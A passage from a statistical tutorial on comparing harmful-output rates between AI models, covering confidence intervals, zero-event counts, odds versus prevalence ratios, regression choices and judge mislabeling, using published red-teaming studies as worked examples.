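If some responses are missing, pooling all responses can give a different rate from averaging within each prompt and then across prompts. Suppose one prompt has ten responses, all harmful, and another has two, both safe. Pooling gives 10/12 = 83%, while averaging within prompts first gives 50%. Latif and colleagues average within prompts first when they score final answers, and they recommend reporting the share of responses that contained an answer. *The Tokens Strike Back* pools the responses. Averaging within prompts first seems the better default, because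 pooling gives more weight to prompts with fewer missing responses.

Prompts can also come in families, such as one request translated into five languages or wrapped in ten different jailbreaks. The tester should then resample whole families. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for this kind of grouping on three capability tests. The correction made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a math test that translates each question into many languages, 3 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and only 1.1 times as large on a second reading test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that grouping a benchmark's 12,032 questions into 14 subjects could change the conclusion about whether neighboring models on the leaderboard differed.

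### These prompts or similar ones

All the correct intervals so far treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population. A tester may instead want to know only how the models compare on these 500 prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Their tests concern correct answers, but the distinction applies equally to harmful ones.

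On a fixed set, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and only the variation between responses to the same prompt counts. With an intraclass correlation of 0.8, that is 20% of the naive variance, or 0.2 × 0.0011 = 0.00022. The same 5,000 responses per model therefore give different intervals for the two questions:

| Question | Analysis | 95% interval for a PR of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How do A and B compare on these 500 prompts? | Variation within prompts only | 1.94 to 2.06 |
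| How do they compare on similar prompts? | Whole prompts as units, paired | 1.74 to 2.30 |
| Neither | All responses treated as independent | 1.87 to 2.13 |

The naive interval is too wide for comparing models on the benchmark itself and too narrow for comparing them on the wider population of questions. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on that wider population. Keller and colleagues show that mixed-effects models can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, but they require extra assumptions.

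An interval for the fixed set requires at least two responses per prompt, because a single response doesn't show how much a model's responses vary. If each model always gives the same response to a given prompt at a temperature of 0, the ratio on the fixed set is 2.0 according to that judge, with no sampling error.

The fixed-set interval suits a developer who reruns the same test on every new version of a model and wants to know whether a change is real. Most published claims are broader. A claim such as "A is twice as likely as B to give a harmful response to requests like these" needs the wider interval and prompts that resemble a random sample of such requests. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models misuse stored memories, states this assumption when it resamples prompts. Few prompt sets strictly satisfy it, because people usually write or select prompts to cover a list of topics.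 The interval does not account for kinds of prompt missing from the set.

### A handful of harmful responses

Suppose model A gives 6 harmful responses to 2,000 prompts and model B gives 2 to another 2,000. The prevalence ratio is 3.0. The variance of its log is almost exactly 1/6 + 1/2 = 0.67, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 15. The odds ratio is (6/1,994)/(2/1,998) = 3.006, with nearly the same interval, so the choice of ratio makes no practical difference here.

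The large number of prompts hardly narrows the interval, because its width depends on the number of harmful responses. The interval would be the same with 6 and 2 harmful responses in 20,000 prompts, but 1.8 to 5.0 with 60 and 20. The evidence is also weak because, if the models were equally safe and each of the eight harmful responses were equally likely to come from either, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would happen 29% of the time.

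Even the limits of 0.6 and 15 are rough, because the formula assumes that the log of the ratio follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation with only two events. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*), 95% normal-theory intervals for accuracy on 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Miller recommends normal-theory intervals for tests with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than Bowyer et al.'s title suggests. For a prevalence ratio, though, even 2,000 prompts can be a small test if only a few responses are harmful.

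The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of small counts. A random draw of 2,000 of B's prompts, with replacement, misses both prompts that produced harmful outputs with probability (1 − 2/2,000)^2,000 = 13.5%, and the ratio then has a zero in the denominator. Since this happens in more than 2.5% of draws, the 95% interval has no finite upper limit. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for small tests, as do Bowyer and colleagues.

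Having many responses to a few prompts isn't enough either. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) collected 84 responses to each of 20 prompts. For one comparison of harmful compliance, a standard regression test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a cluster bootstrap gave 0.18 because a few bootstrap draws contained almost no variation in harmful compliance. The paper relies on the 0.025, but neither p-value is very reliable with only 20 prompts.

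### No harmful responses from the reference model

If model A gives 6 harmful responses in 2,000 and model B gives none, the prevalence ratio and odds ratio of A to B are undefined, because both divide by zero. The standard error formula also fails, because it divides by each model's number of harmful responses. A bootstrap fails too, because every resample of B's responses contains no harmful ones.

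B's true rate may still be above zero, but the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit. If B's rate is p, the probability of seeing no harmful response in n independent tries is (1−p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so B's rate is probably below 3/2,000 = 0.15%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no complications, provided they have more than 30 patients. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% instead of 5% and is about 3.7/n, or 0.18%. Both versions assume independent tries, so 2,000 responses to 200 prompts don't count as 2,000 independent tries.

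Dividing A's rate of 0.3% by B's upper limit of 0.15% does not show that A is at least twice as harmful, because it ignores the uncertainty in A's rate. A score interval accounts for the uncertainty in both rates. It contains every value of the ratio that a score test does not reject given the counts. When harm is rare, both models have the same number of responses, and the reference model has no harmful ones, the lower limit is approximately the compared model's count of harmful responses divided by 1.96² = 3.84. For 6 against 0, the interval runs from about 6/3.84 = 1.6 to infinity.

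Climate scientists face the same problem. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) compares 400 simulations of the Texas summer of 2011 with modern greenhouse gas levels and 400 with 1855 levels. The recorded heat occurred in 2 of the modern simulations and none of the 1855 ones. The score method gave a 90% interval for the ratio from 0.74 to infinity, and a likelihood-ratio method gave 1.04 to infinity, so whether the interval excluded 1 depended on the method. With a milder definition of extreme heat, the counts were 43 and 0, and the score interval started at 16. The evidence can therefore be weak or strong when the upper limit is infinite. The likelihood-ratio intervals were often too narrow in the study's simulations, and for simple counts the paper recommends either the score method or a slower exact method.

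Another remedy is to add 0.5 to every cell of the two-by-two table. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, compare this with several alternatives, including adding 1. For 6 against 0 in 2,000, the results are:

| Added to each cell | PR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5/0.5 = 13 | 0.7 to 231 |
| 1 | 7/1 = 7 | 0.9 to 57 |

The ratio falls from 13 to 7 because of the constant the analyst picked, so neither number is a finding about the models. Wei and colleagues need a correction of this kind to combine many medical studies, but a tester with only one comparison doesn't need one.

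Bayesian estimates have a similar weakness. They start from a prior, a distribution of plausible rates before the test, and update it with the counts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a uniform prior for small tests, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Their code draws plausible rates for both models and calculates the difference and the odds ratio. Dividing one rate by the other gives the prevalence ratio. If A produces 6 harmful outputs in 2,000 and B produces 0 in 2,000, the median ratio is about 9.6, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to about 280. Another common prior, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. It gives a median of about 27 and an interval from 2.0 to about 13,000. Under both priors, the probability that A's rate is higher than B's is above 99%. The estimated ratios differ so much because the test contains almost no information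 about how small B's rate is.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that such default priors are unrealistic for rare events and that analysts should use what they already know. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of serious reactions. With a prior based on the old agent's known rate of 0.15%, the limit is 0.11%. A tester could similarly base a prior on the previous version of a model, but would need to publish the prior and show the result with a different one. Otherwise, a developer who expects its new model to be safe could build that expectation into the result.

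They also warn that a cautious estimate can backfire. One of the authors had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies without it had correctly tested negative. When they used the rule of three to estimate the false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. When they used their own best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%, so the cautious estimate had made the disorder look less likely. In a model comparison, a cautiously high rate for the reference model likewise makes the prevalence ratio too low and the other model look better than it should.

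When the reference model, B, has no harmful responses, a tester should therefore report the counts instead of a single ratio, such as "6 of 2,000 for A and 0 of 2,000 for B". The tester can then add the upper limit for B's rate and the lower limit for the ratio. The same advice applies when only A has no harmful responses, because the prevalence ratio is then 0, which a reader could take to mean that A never gives harmful responses.

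There is no exact cutoff for when nonzero counts are too small to support a ratio. With 6 harmful responses from A and 2 from B, one more from B would reduce the ratio from 3.0 to 2.0. A ratio that a single response can change this much doesn't belong in a headline, but it can appear after the counts if its interval is next to it.

If neither model gives a harmful response, adding 0.5 to each cell produces a prevalence ratio of exactly 1.0. Its interval runs from 0.02 to 50, so the ratio is not evidence that the models are equally safe. The test shows only that each model's rate on such prompts is probably below 0.15%. Finding out which model is safer would take more prompts or harder ones.

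## What regression models report, and how to get a prevalence ratio from them

Papers that compare several models over many prompts often report odds ratios from a regression, usually a mixed-effects logistic regression, which accounts for some prompts being harder to refuse than others. This odds ratio can be several times as large as the one calculated directly from two models' harmful-output rates, even when both models answered the same prompts and the analysis has no errors.

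### An intercept for every prompt

For prompt i, the regression assumes:

log odds of a harmful response = α + βx + u_i

Here x is 1 for the compared model and 0 for the reference model, and α sets the reference model's odds on an average prompt. The last term, u_i, is the prompt's own intercept, which is positive for prompts that tend to draw harmful responses from both models and negative for prompts that both usually refuse. The regression assumes that these intercepts follow a normal distribution around 0 and estimates its standard deviation, σ. If people label the responses, a similar intercept for each rater can account for differences in how strict they are.

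Switching from the reference model to the compared model adds β to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^β. The prompt's intercept stays the same, so e^β is a conditional odds ratio, comparing the two models on the same prompt. In the tutorial *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery*, the odds ratio from a multilevel regression likewise compares patients within the same hospital.

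For models A and B, a regression with prompt intercepts gives an odds ratio of 6.0, while the marginal odds ratio is 2.67. The 6.0 equals the matched-pairs odds ratio from the paired table (120/20). On any single prompt, the probability that only A fails divided by the probability that only B fails equals A's odds of failing divided by B's. The prompt's intercept cancels, so this ratio is e^β on every prompt, and 120/20 estimates it.

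### Why the odds ratio shrinks when prompts are pooled

Suppose half of the prompts in a test are easy to refuse and half are hard, and both models answer all of them. (These rates are invented.)

| Prompts | Reference model | Compared model | PR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to refuse | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Hard to refuse | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| All | 30% | 70% | 2.33 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 overall. Confounding can't explain the difference, because both models faced the same mix of prompts. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* points out that it appears even in an ideal randomized trial of any size, whenever the regression includes a characteristic that predicts the outcome.

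The overall prevalence ratio is an average of the two groups' prevalence ratios, weighted by each group's share of the reference model's harmful responses. The easy prompts produce 10 of every 60 of those responses and the hard prompts produce the other 50, so the average is 5.0 × 1/6 + 1.8 × 5/6 = 2.33. As most people would expect, this average always lies between the two groups' ratios, whereas the overall odds ratio of 5.4 is lower than the odds ratio in either group.

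To see why, plot the compared model's rate against the reference model's rate, with one point per group. A constant prevalence ratio puts all the points on a straight line, p1 = PR × p0, and so does a constant risk difference. A constant odds ratio of 9 puts them on a curve:

p1 = 9p0/(1 + 8p0)

This curve passes through the points (10%, 50%) and (50%, 90%), and at a reference rate of 30% it gives 79%. Pooling the two groups averages their rates, giving 30% and 70%. This point is below the curve because the curve bends, so the overall odds ratio is less than 9. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* gives the general rule that a measure is collapsible if its curve is a straight line. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials*, a guide for trial statisticians, accordingly lists the risk difference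 and the risk ratio as collapsible and the odds ratio as non-collapsible.

The gap grows with the variation between prompts. *Making apples from oranges* describes an imaginary trial in which treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, and another characteristic spreads the patients' log odds evenly from −10 to 10. The average rate is 50.0% without treatment and 61.5% with it, so the marginal odds ratio is only 1.6 and the ratio of rates is 1.2. Most patients' rates are so close to 0% or 100% that multiplying the odds by 10 hardly changes them.

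The odds ratio does have an advantage in the two-group example, because it is the same in both groups. Applying the conditional odds ratio of 9 to the reference model's rates correctly predicts the compared model's rate in each group. Applying the overall prevalence ratio of 2.33 instead predicts 23% for the easy prompts and an impossible 117% for the hard ones. So a single odds ratio can describe how two models differ across prompts when a single prevalence ratio can't. But it doesn't show how many times as often the compared model gave a harmful response.

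### Reported odds ratios of 29 and 107

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tested four models that accept both text and images. They used 363 adversarial scenarios, each with a text-only version and a version with an image, in US English and Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, producing 52,272 ratings. Each rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, so the published rates are shares of ratings rather than responses.

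The paper's regression has an intercept for each scenario and each rater. The table compares the regression's odds ratios with the prevalence ratios and crude odds ratios recalculated from the published rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest overall rate, is the reference model.

| Compared model and condition | Rates | PR | Crude OR | Reported OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large, English text | 55.4% and 11.6% | 4.8 | 9.5 | 29.3 |
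| Qwen Omni, English text | 30.5% and 11.6% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5, English text | 17.7% and 11.6% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Pixtral Large, Spanish text | 33.3% and 12.3% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5, all conditions | 14.7% and 11.3% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.43 |

In the first row, the prevalence ratio is 0.554/0.116 = 4.8 and the crude odds ratio is (0.554/0.446)/(0.116/0.884) = 9.5. The crude odds ratio is larger because Pixtral's rate is high, and the further increase to 29.3 comes mostly from non-collapsibility. The 29.3 cannot mean "29 times as likely", because with a baseline rate of 0.116 the prevalence ratio cannot exceed 1/0.116 = 8.6.

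In the last row, all three measures are nearly equal because the two models' overall rates are low and close together. None of them shows that the difference between the models is confined to English. In English, GPT-5's rate was 18.1% and Claude's was 11.3%, a prevalence ratio of 1.60. In Spanish, the rates were 11.2% and 11.4%, a ratio of 0.98.

A standard approximation predicts how much an odds ratio shrinks when an analyst averages over prompts:

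marginal log OR ≈ conditional log OR / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

The constant 0.346 comes from replacing the logistic curve with a normal curve of similar shape, for which the average has an exact formula. Ford and colleagues report a σ of 1.74 for prompts. This is a lot of variation, since a prompt one standard deviation harder than average has e^1.74 = 5.7 times the average prompt's odds of a harmful rating. For Pixtral and Claude on English text:

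1. The variance σ² is 1.74² = 3.03.
2. The divisor is √(1 + 0.346 × 3.03) = 1.43.
3. The reported log odds ratio is ln(29.3) = 3.38, and 3.38/1.43 = 2.36.
4. Transforming back gives e^2.36 = 10.6.

Variation between prompts thus accounts for most of the gap between 29.3 and the crude 9.5, and variation between raters probably accounts for much of the rest. Ford and colleagues don't report the rater variance, but if it were 0.43, as in an earlier study with the same scenarios, the prediction would fall to 9.8. Dividing the logs of the other three text-only odds ratios (5.4, 1.9 and 6.0) by 1.43, which adjusts only for prompts, gives odds ratios of 3.2, 1.6 and 3.5, all close to the crude values.

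The earlier study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), collected 47,408 ratings of four older models from 17 annotators, in English only. For prompts with images, the text gives a regression coefficient of 4.27 for Pixtral 12B compared with GPT-4o, or an odds ratio of e^4.27 = 71.5. But the full coefficient table gives 4.67 (95% interval 4.52 to 4.81). The two models' estimated log odds in another table, 0.83 and −3.84, also differ by 4.67, so 4.27 looks like a misprint, and the odds ratio is e^4.67 = 107.

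The rates behind this odds ratio were 61.2% for Pixtral 12B and 8.4% for GPT-4o, which give a prevalence ratio of 7.3 and a crude odds ratio of 17. The reported variances are 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for raters, which add up to 4.10, so the divisor is √(1 + 0.346 × 4.10) = 1.56. Dividing the log odds ratio of 4.67 by 1.56 gives 3.00, and e^3.00 is 20. Variation between prompts and raters therefore again explains most of the difference between the reported odds ratio of 107 and the crude 17. Most of the remaining gap, between 20 and 17, could come from the other terms in the regression, such as attack strategy, and from the approximation itself.

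Savoldi and colleagues' odds ratio of about 30 for Voxtral, next to a crude prevalence ratio of 9.4, is conditional in the same way.

The usual formula for converting an odds ratio to a prevalence ratio gives the wrong answer here, because it needs a marginal odds ratio and 29.3 is not one. Claude's odds on English text are 0.116/0.884 = 0.131. Multiplying them by 29.3 gives Pixtral odds of 3.84, or a rate of 79%, but the raters' figure was 55%. The prevalence ratio would be 6.8 instead of 4.8.

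Ford and colleagues argue that regressions of this kind should replace aggregate attack success rates, because the choice of prompt explains more of the variation in harm than the choice of model does. An aggregate rate does depend heavily on which prompts a benchmark contains, but the conditional odds ratio between two models can also vary with language. For Pixtral and Claude on text prompts, it is 29.3 in English and 6.0 in Spanish. The odds ratio also doesn't show how often either model fails, so the comparisons in the table above are possible only because the paper published the rates as well.

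The published intervals, such as 24.9 to 34.0 for Pixtral and Claude on English text, are also probably too narrow. Nine people rated each response, but the regression has no term for the individual response, so it treats nine ratings of one bad response from Pixtral almost as if they were nine separate failures.

### Log-binomial regression

An analyst who needs a regression can choose one whose coefficients are prevalence ratios. Log-binomial regression replaces the log odds with the logarithm of the rate:

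log(p) = α + βx + terms for prompt category and so on

Now e^β is the prevalence ratio. The method still treats each response as a yes/no outcome, as logistic regression does.

A rate can't exceed 100%, so log(p) can't exceed 0, but the right-hand side of the equation has no upper limit. When the best-fitting line reaches 100% somewhere in the data, standard software often fails to find a solution.

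Petersen and Deddens (2008), in *A comparison of two methods for estimating prevalence ratios*, measured how often this happens. They simulated 1,000 samples of 100 people for each setting, with one continuous characteristic that ranged from 0 to 10. The prevalence at the midpoint of that range was 30%, 50% or 70%, and the slope was zero, medium or steep. With a zero slope, the software found a solution in at least 99% of samples. With a steep slope, it found one in 90.9% of samples at a prevalence of 30%, 93.5% at 50% and 70.3% at 70%. In that last setting, the true prevalence at the top of the range is about 94%, so the estimated prevalence there can reach 100% if the estimated slope is even slightly too steep.

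Petersen and Deddens get around the failures by combining 999 copies of the data with one copy in which the yes and no outcomes are swapped. This moves the solution slightly away from the 100% limit, so the software can find it.

Log-binomial regression can also fail to find a solution when no characteristic is continuous. Ibáñez-Pinilla, Villalba-Niño and Olaya-Galán (2023), in *Negative log-binomial model with optimal robust variance to estimate the prevalence ratio*, analyzed a survey of 5,810 Colombian workers, 96.1% of whom were at risk of using psychoactive substances. The model found no solution for the association with depression, for which the crude prevalence ratio was 1.09 and the odds ratio was 3.56. A jailbreak that works almost every time would produce similarly high rates of harmful output.

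### Modified Poisson regression

Modified Poisson regression uses the same equation for log(p) but treats the outcome as a count with no upper limit, so the software rarely has trouble finding a solution. This assumption is wrong for yes/no data and makes the ordinary standard errors too large, because it sets the variance to p instead of p(1−p). At a rate of 96%, the assumed variance is 25 times the true one.

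A robust standard error solves this by using the actual scatter of the data instead of the assumed variance. Petersen and Deddens credit Barros and Hirakata with this remedy and note that Zou proposed it independently in 2004, with instructions for standard software. In an evaluation, the analyst should also tell the software that all responses to one prompt belong together, which makes the standard error cluster-robust. For models A and B, the choices give:

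| Standard error | Log PR | 95% interval for a PR of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Poisson | √(1/200 + 1/100) = 0.122 | 1.57 to 2.54 |
| Robust, responses separate | √0.011 = 0.105 | 1.63 to 2.46 |
| Robust, clustered by prompt | √0.007 = 0.084 | 1.70 to 2.36 |

The last two rows match the intervals calculated earlier by hand for separate prompts and for a paired design.

Cluster-robust standard errors need a reasonable number of prompts. In *Getting It Right*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2025) study trials that randomize whole groups, such as schools or hospitals. They warn that with fewer than about 40 groups, the usual robust standard error is too small and produces too many false positives. They recommend a corrected standard error and a t-distribution instead of a normal one. In a safety evaluation, the responses to each prompt form a group, so a test with 20 prompts needs the correction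 even if it has thousands of responses.

In Petersen and Deddens's simulations, modified Poisson and log-binomial regression performed almost equally well. At a prevalence of 70% with a steep slope, the true coefficient was 0.0600, and the average estimates were 0.0614 and 0.0598. Log-binomial regression detected the effect in 82.5% of samples and modified Poisson in 81.5%. With samples of 1,000, the estimates were essentially the same.

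The methods differed more on small sets of real data. In a 39-trial experiment on breathing and blood vessels, log-binomial regression gave an estimated ratio of 2.16 for air volume, while modified Poisson gave 4.31. Modified Poisson also predicted probabilities above 1 for three of the trials, with a maximum of 1.82. In a study of nerve pain, it predicted probabilities above 1 for nine of the 60 patients.

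Petersen and Deddens prefer log-binomial regression for this reason, but only when its equation is correct, meaning that the prevalence ratio is the same for every kind of prompt. The two-group example doesn't meet that condition, because its prevalence ratios are 5.0 and 1.8. When both regressions are fitted to it with a term for prompt group, log-binomial regression gives a single ratio of about 2.1, because it puts more weight on the group with high rates. Modified Poisson regression gives 2.33, which is exactly the ratio of the overall rates.

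Modified Poisson therefore seems better for an overall comparison of two models on the same prompts, but it is poor at predicting rates in each group. In this example, it predicts 18% and 42% for the easy prompts, where the true rates are 10% and 50%.

### Averaging predicted rates

The third route keeps logistic regression and converts its results into rates before dividing. The analyst proceeds as follows:

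1. Fit the logistic regression, including the terms for prompts.
2. Predict the reference model's rate on every prompt, and then the compared model's rate on every prompt.
3. Average each model's predicted rates over the prompts.
4. Divide the compared model's average by the reference model's.

In the two-group example, the predictions are 10% and 50% for the reference model and 50% and 90% for the compared model. The averages are 30% and 70%, so the prevalence ratio is 2.33. No prediction can exceed 100%, and the regression can use the fact that the odds ratio is the same in both groups while the report gives readers the prevalence ratio instead.

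Predicting both rates for one typical prompt, a tempting shortcut, changes the prevalence ratio more than swapping steps 3 and 4 does. For example, a prompt halfway between the two groups on the log-odds scale has rates of 25% and 75%, which give a ratio of 3.0 instead of 2.33.

The shortcut can be far more misleading in real data. Van Doren and Ford list each model's estimated probability from their regression for a typical prompt and a typical rater. For prompts with images, it is 2.1% for GPT-4o and 69.7% for Pixtral 12B, a ratio of 33. The observed rates were 8.4% and 61.2%, a ratio of 7.3. GPT-4o almost never fails on a typical prompt, and most of its failures come from much harder prompts. Dividing both log odds by 1.56, as in the earlier approximation, gives averages of 7.8% and 63.0%, close to the observed rates. A reader who sees "estimated probabilities" or "marginal means" in a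 paper should check whether they are averages over prompts or values for a typical prompt.

The shortcut is acceptable when predictions for a typical case barely differ from the averages. *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* uses both methods to compare asthma prevalence between children whose mothers probably had mental health problems and other children, across 24 neighborhoods in Salvador, Brazil. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.87. The prevalence ratio was 1.52 when predicted for one typical child and 1.54 when predictions were averaged over all the children. The paper's formulas leave out the neighborhood intercepts, which is reasonable if neighborhoods differ little. Prompts usually differ too much for that, so an analyst has to average over their intercepts as well.

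The same paper compares two ways of getting a confidence interval for the averaged ratio. The delta method, which approximates the variance with a formula, gave 1.24 to 1.91, and the percentiles of a cluster bootstrap gave 1.32 to 1.93. In the paper's simulations, the delta method did better with few clusters.

The interval is easier to calculate with a Bayesian regression, which produces a few thousand sets of plausible values for all the coefficients. The analyst calculates the averaged rates and their ratio for each set, and the interval is the middle 95% of these ratios.

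*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for such regressions. It fits the data on the log-odds scale but reports most model comparisons as rates. On a coding benchmark, for example, its intervals for the rate of correct answers are 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dividing the midpoints gives a ratio of 0.50/0.37 = 1.35. The calculation is the same for rates of harmful outputs.

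Luettgau and colleagues' data also show how extremely test items can vary. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, the models usually passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten. A regression that allowed extra variation in each task's success rate fitted these results better than an ordinary one. If σ were 4 on such a test, a marginal odds ratio of 2 would correspond to a conditional odds ratio of roughly 6.

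Averaging also requires the analyst to specify a mix of prompts. In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items gives 78%, because most are reasoning items. Weighting the two subjects equally, as their regression does, gives about 66%. A safety benchmark with 50 prompts about weapons and 500 about insults requires the same choice, which could change the prevalence ratio between two models.

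### When the two rates are enough

Comparing overall rates doesn't require a regression model if the paired design is complete, meaning that both models have the same number of responses to every prompt, scored by the same raters. Neither model then gets an easier test, so dividing one overall rate by the other gives the prevalence ratio for that set of prompts.

In a complete design, the prevalence ratio from modified Poisson regression equals the crude one whatever prompt characteristics the analyst adds, as long as no term lets the ratio between the models vary from prompt to prompt. This is because the regression's predicted number of harmful responses equals the observed number for each model. Since the regression predicts p1 = PR × p0 on every prompt, the ratio of the two totals must also equal PR. For models A and B, that ratio is 200/100 = 2.0, with or without adjustment for prompt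 category. By contrast, adding prompt terms to a logistic regression changes the odds ratio from 2.67 to 6.0.

A regression can still be useful for testing whether a difference is due to chance. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran each of 61 published medical cases 20 times with misleading input from a clinician and 20 times without it. They tested each difference with a mixed-effects logistic regression that had an intercept for each case, but they reported its size as a difference between overall rates. With misleading input, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often. They state that the tests are conditional and the proportions marginal. The one weakness is the error bars on those proportions, which use a formula for independent responses and so treat 20 runs of a case as 20 different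 cases.

Adjustment becomes necessary when the models didn't get the same test. Suppose that in the two-group example, technical errors removed most of the reference model's responses to hard prompts, leaving it with 80% easy prompts and 20% hard ones. Its overall rate would fall from 30% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, and the crude prevalence ratio would rise from 2.33 to 70/18 = 3.9. The methods now disagree:

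| Method | PR |
|---|---|
| Crude ratio | 3.9 |
| Modified Poisson with a term for prompt group | 3.1 |
| Averaged logistic predictions, half easy and half hard | 2.33 |

Modified Poisson removes only part of the error because it assumes one prevalence ratio for both groups. Averaging recovers 2.33 because the odds ratio is constant in this example. If the odds ratio differed between groups, the analyst would need a term that lets the difference between the models vary by group. A simpler remedy is to drop every prompt that lacks a response from either model, provided the errors that caused the missing responses were unrelated to how harmful those responses would have been.

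Regression cannot adjust for some differences in testing. In Ford and colleagues' study, one panel rated all the English responses and another all the Spanish ones. Pixtral Large's rate was 50.5% in English and 32.0% in Spanish, and regression cannot show how much of that drop came from a more lenient Spanish panel. Comparisons within a language are safer because the same nine people rated both models. Pixtral's rate was 50.5/31.2 = 1.6 times Qwen Omni's in English and 32.0/35.6 = 0.9 times in Spanish. If the Spanish panel had been equally more lenient toward both models, both rates would have fallen, but Qwen's rose.

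## What happens when the judge mislabels responses

A judge can be inaccurate as well as lenient or strict. With enough labeling errors, a model that produces harmful responses twice as often as another can look only slightly worse, and two equally safe models can look different. The effect on each ratio depends on whether the judge misses harmful responses or flags harmless ones, and on whether it does so equally often for both models.

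### From the true rate to the measured rate

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe, and one minus the specificity is the false-alarm rate. ("Truly" means according to people who apply the same rubric carefully.)

Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98. It flags 180 of the 200 harmful responses and 16 of the 800 safe ones, so the measured rate is 196/1,000 = 19.6%. For any true rate p:

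measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The measured 19.6% is close to the true 20% only because the 20 missed harms and the 16 false alarms nearly cancel, which does not happen at other true rates.

### Missed harms and false alarms

If the judge never labels a harmless response as harmful, the measured rate is sensitivity × p. The sensitivity then cancels out of the prevalence ratio if it is the same for both models. With true rates of 80% and 40% and a sensitivity of 0.9, the measured rates are 72% and 36%, and the prevalence ratio is still 2.0.

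The odds ratio falls from 6.0 to (0.72/0.28)/(0.36/0.64) = 4.6 because the judge counts the harmful responses it misses as safe. This raises the compared model's safe rate from 20% to 28%, a much larger proportional increase than the reference model's, from 60% to 64%.

False alarms distort both ratios. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98:

| True rates | Measured rates | True PR | Measured PR | True OR | Measured OR |
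|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 3.76% and 2.88% | 2.0 | 1.31 | 2.02 | 1.32 |
| 20% and 10% | 19.6% and 10.8% | 2.0 | 1.81 | 2.25 | 2.01 |
| 80% and 40% | 72.4% and 37.2% | 2.0 | 1.95 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

When harm is rare, almost every response is safe, so even a small false-positive rate produces many wrong flags. In 10,000 responses from the 1% model, the judge correctly flags 90 harmful responses and wrongly flags 198 safe ones. It wrongly flags nearly as many, 196, for the 2% model, which pulls the prevalence ratio toward 1. The odds ratio has the same problem. When the harm rates are 80% and 40%, there are fewer safe responses to mislabel, so the prevalence ratio is nearly right, but the odds ratio is about a quarter too low.

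An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. With 5,000 separate responses per model, the top row corresponds to 188 and 144 flagged responses, which give a ratio of 1.31 with an interval from 1.05 to 1.62. This interval excludes the true ratio of 2.0, and a larger test would only narrow it around the wrong value.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the expected measured risk difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.88 here. This factor is positive as long as the judge does better than guessing, so the more harmful model still has the higher expected measured rate.

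### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

If the judge's error rates differ between two models, the models can appear to fail at different rates when they don't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that both fail 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates average 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% for one system, and 76% and 16% for the other. Calculated from the measured rates, the prevalence ratio is 1.3 and the odds ratio is 1.8, when both should be 1.

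When harmful outputs are rare, even a small difference in the judge's false-alarm rate between two models can greatly distort the prevalence ratio. Suppose both models have a true harmful-output rate of 1% and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its false-alarm rate is 3% for one and 1% for the other. The measured rates are 3.87% and 1.89%, so the measured prevalence ratio is 2.05 when the true ratio is 1.

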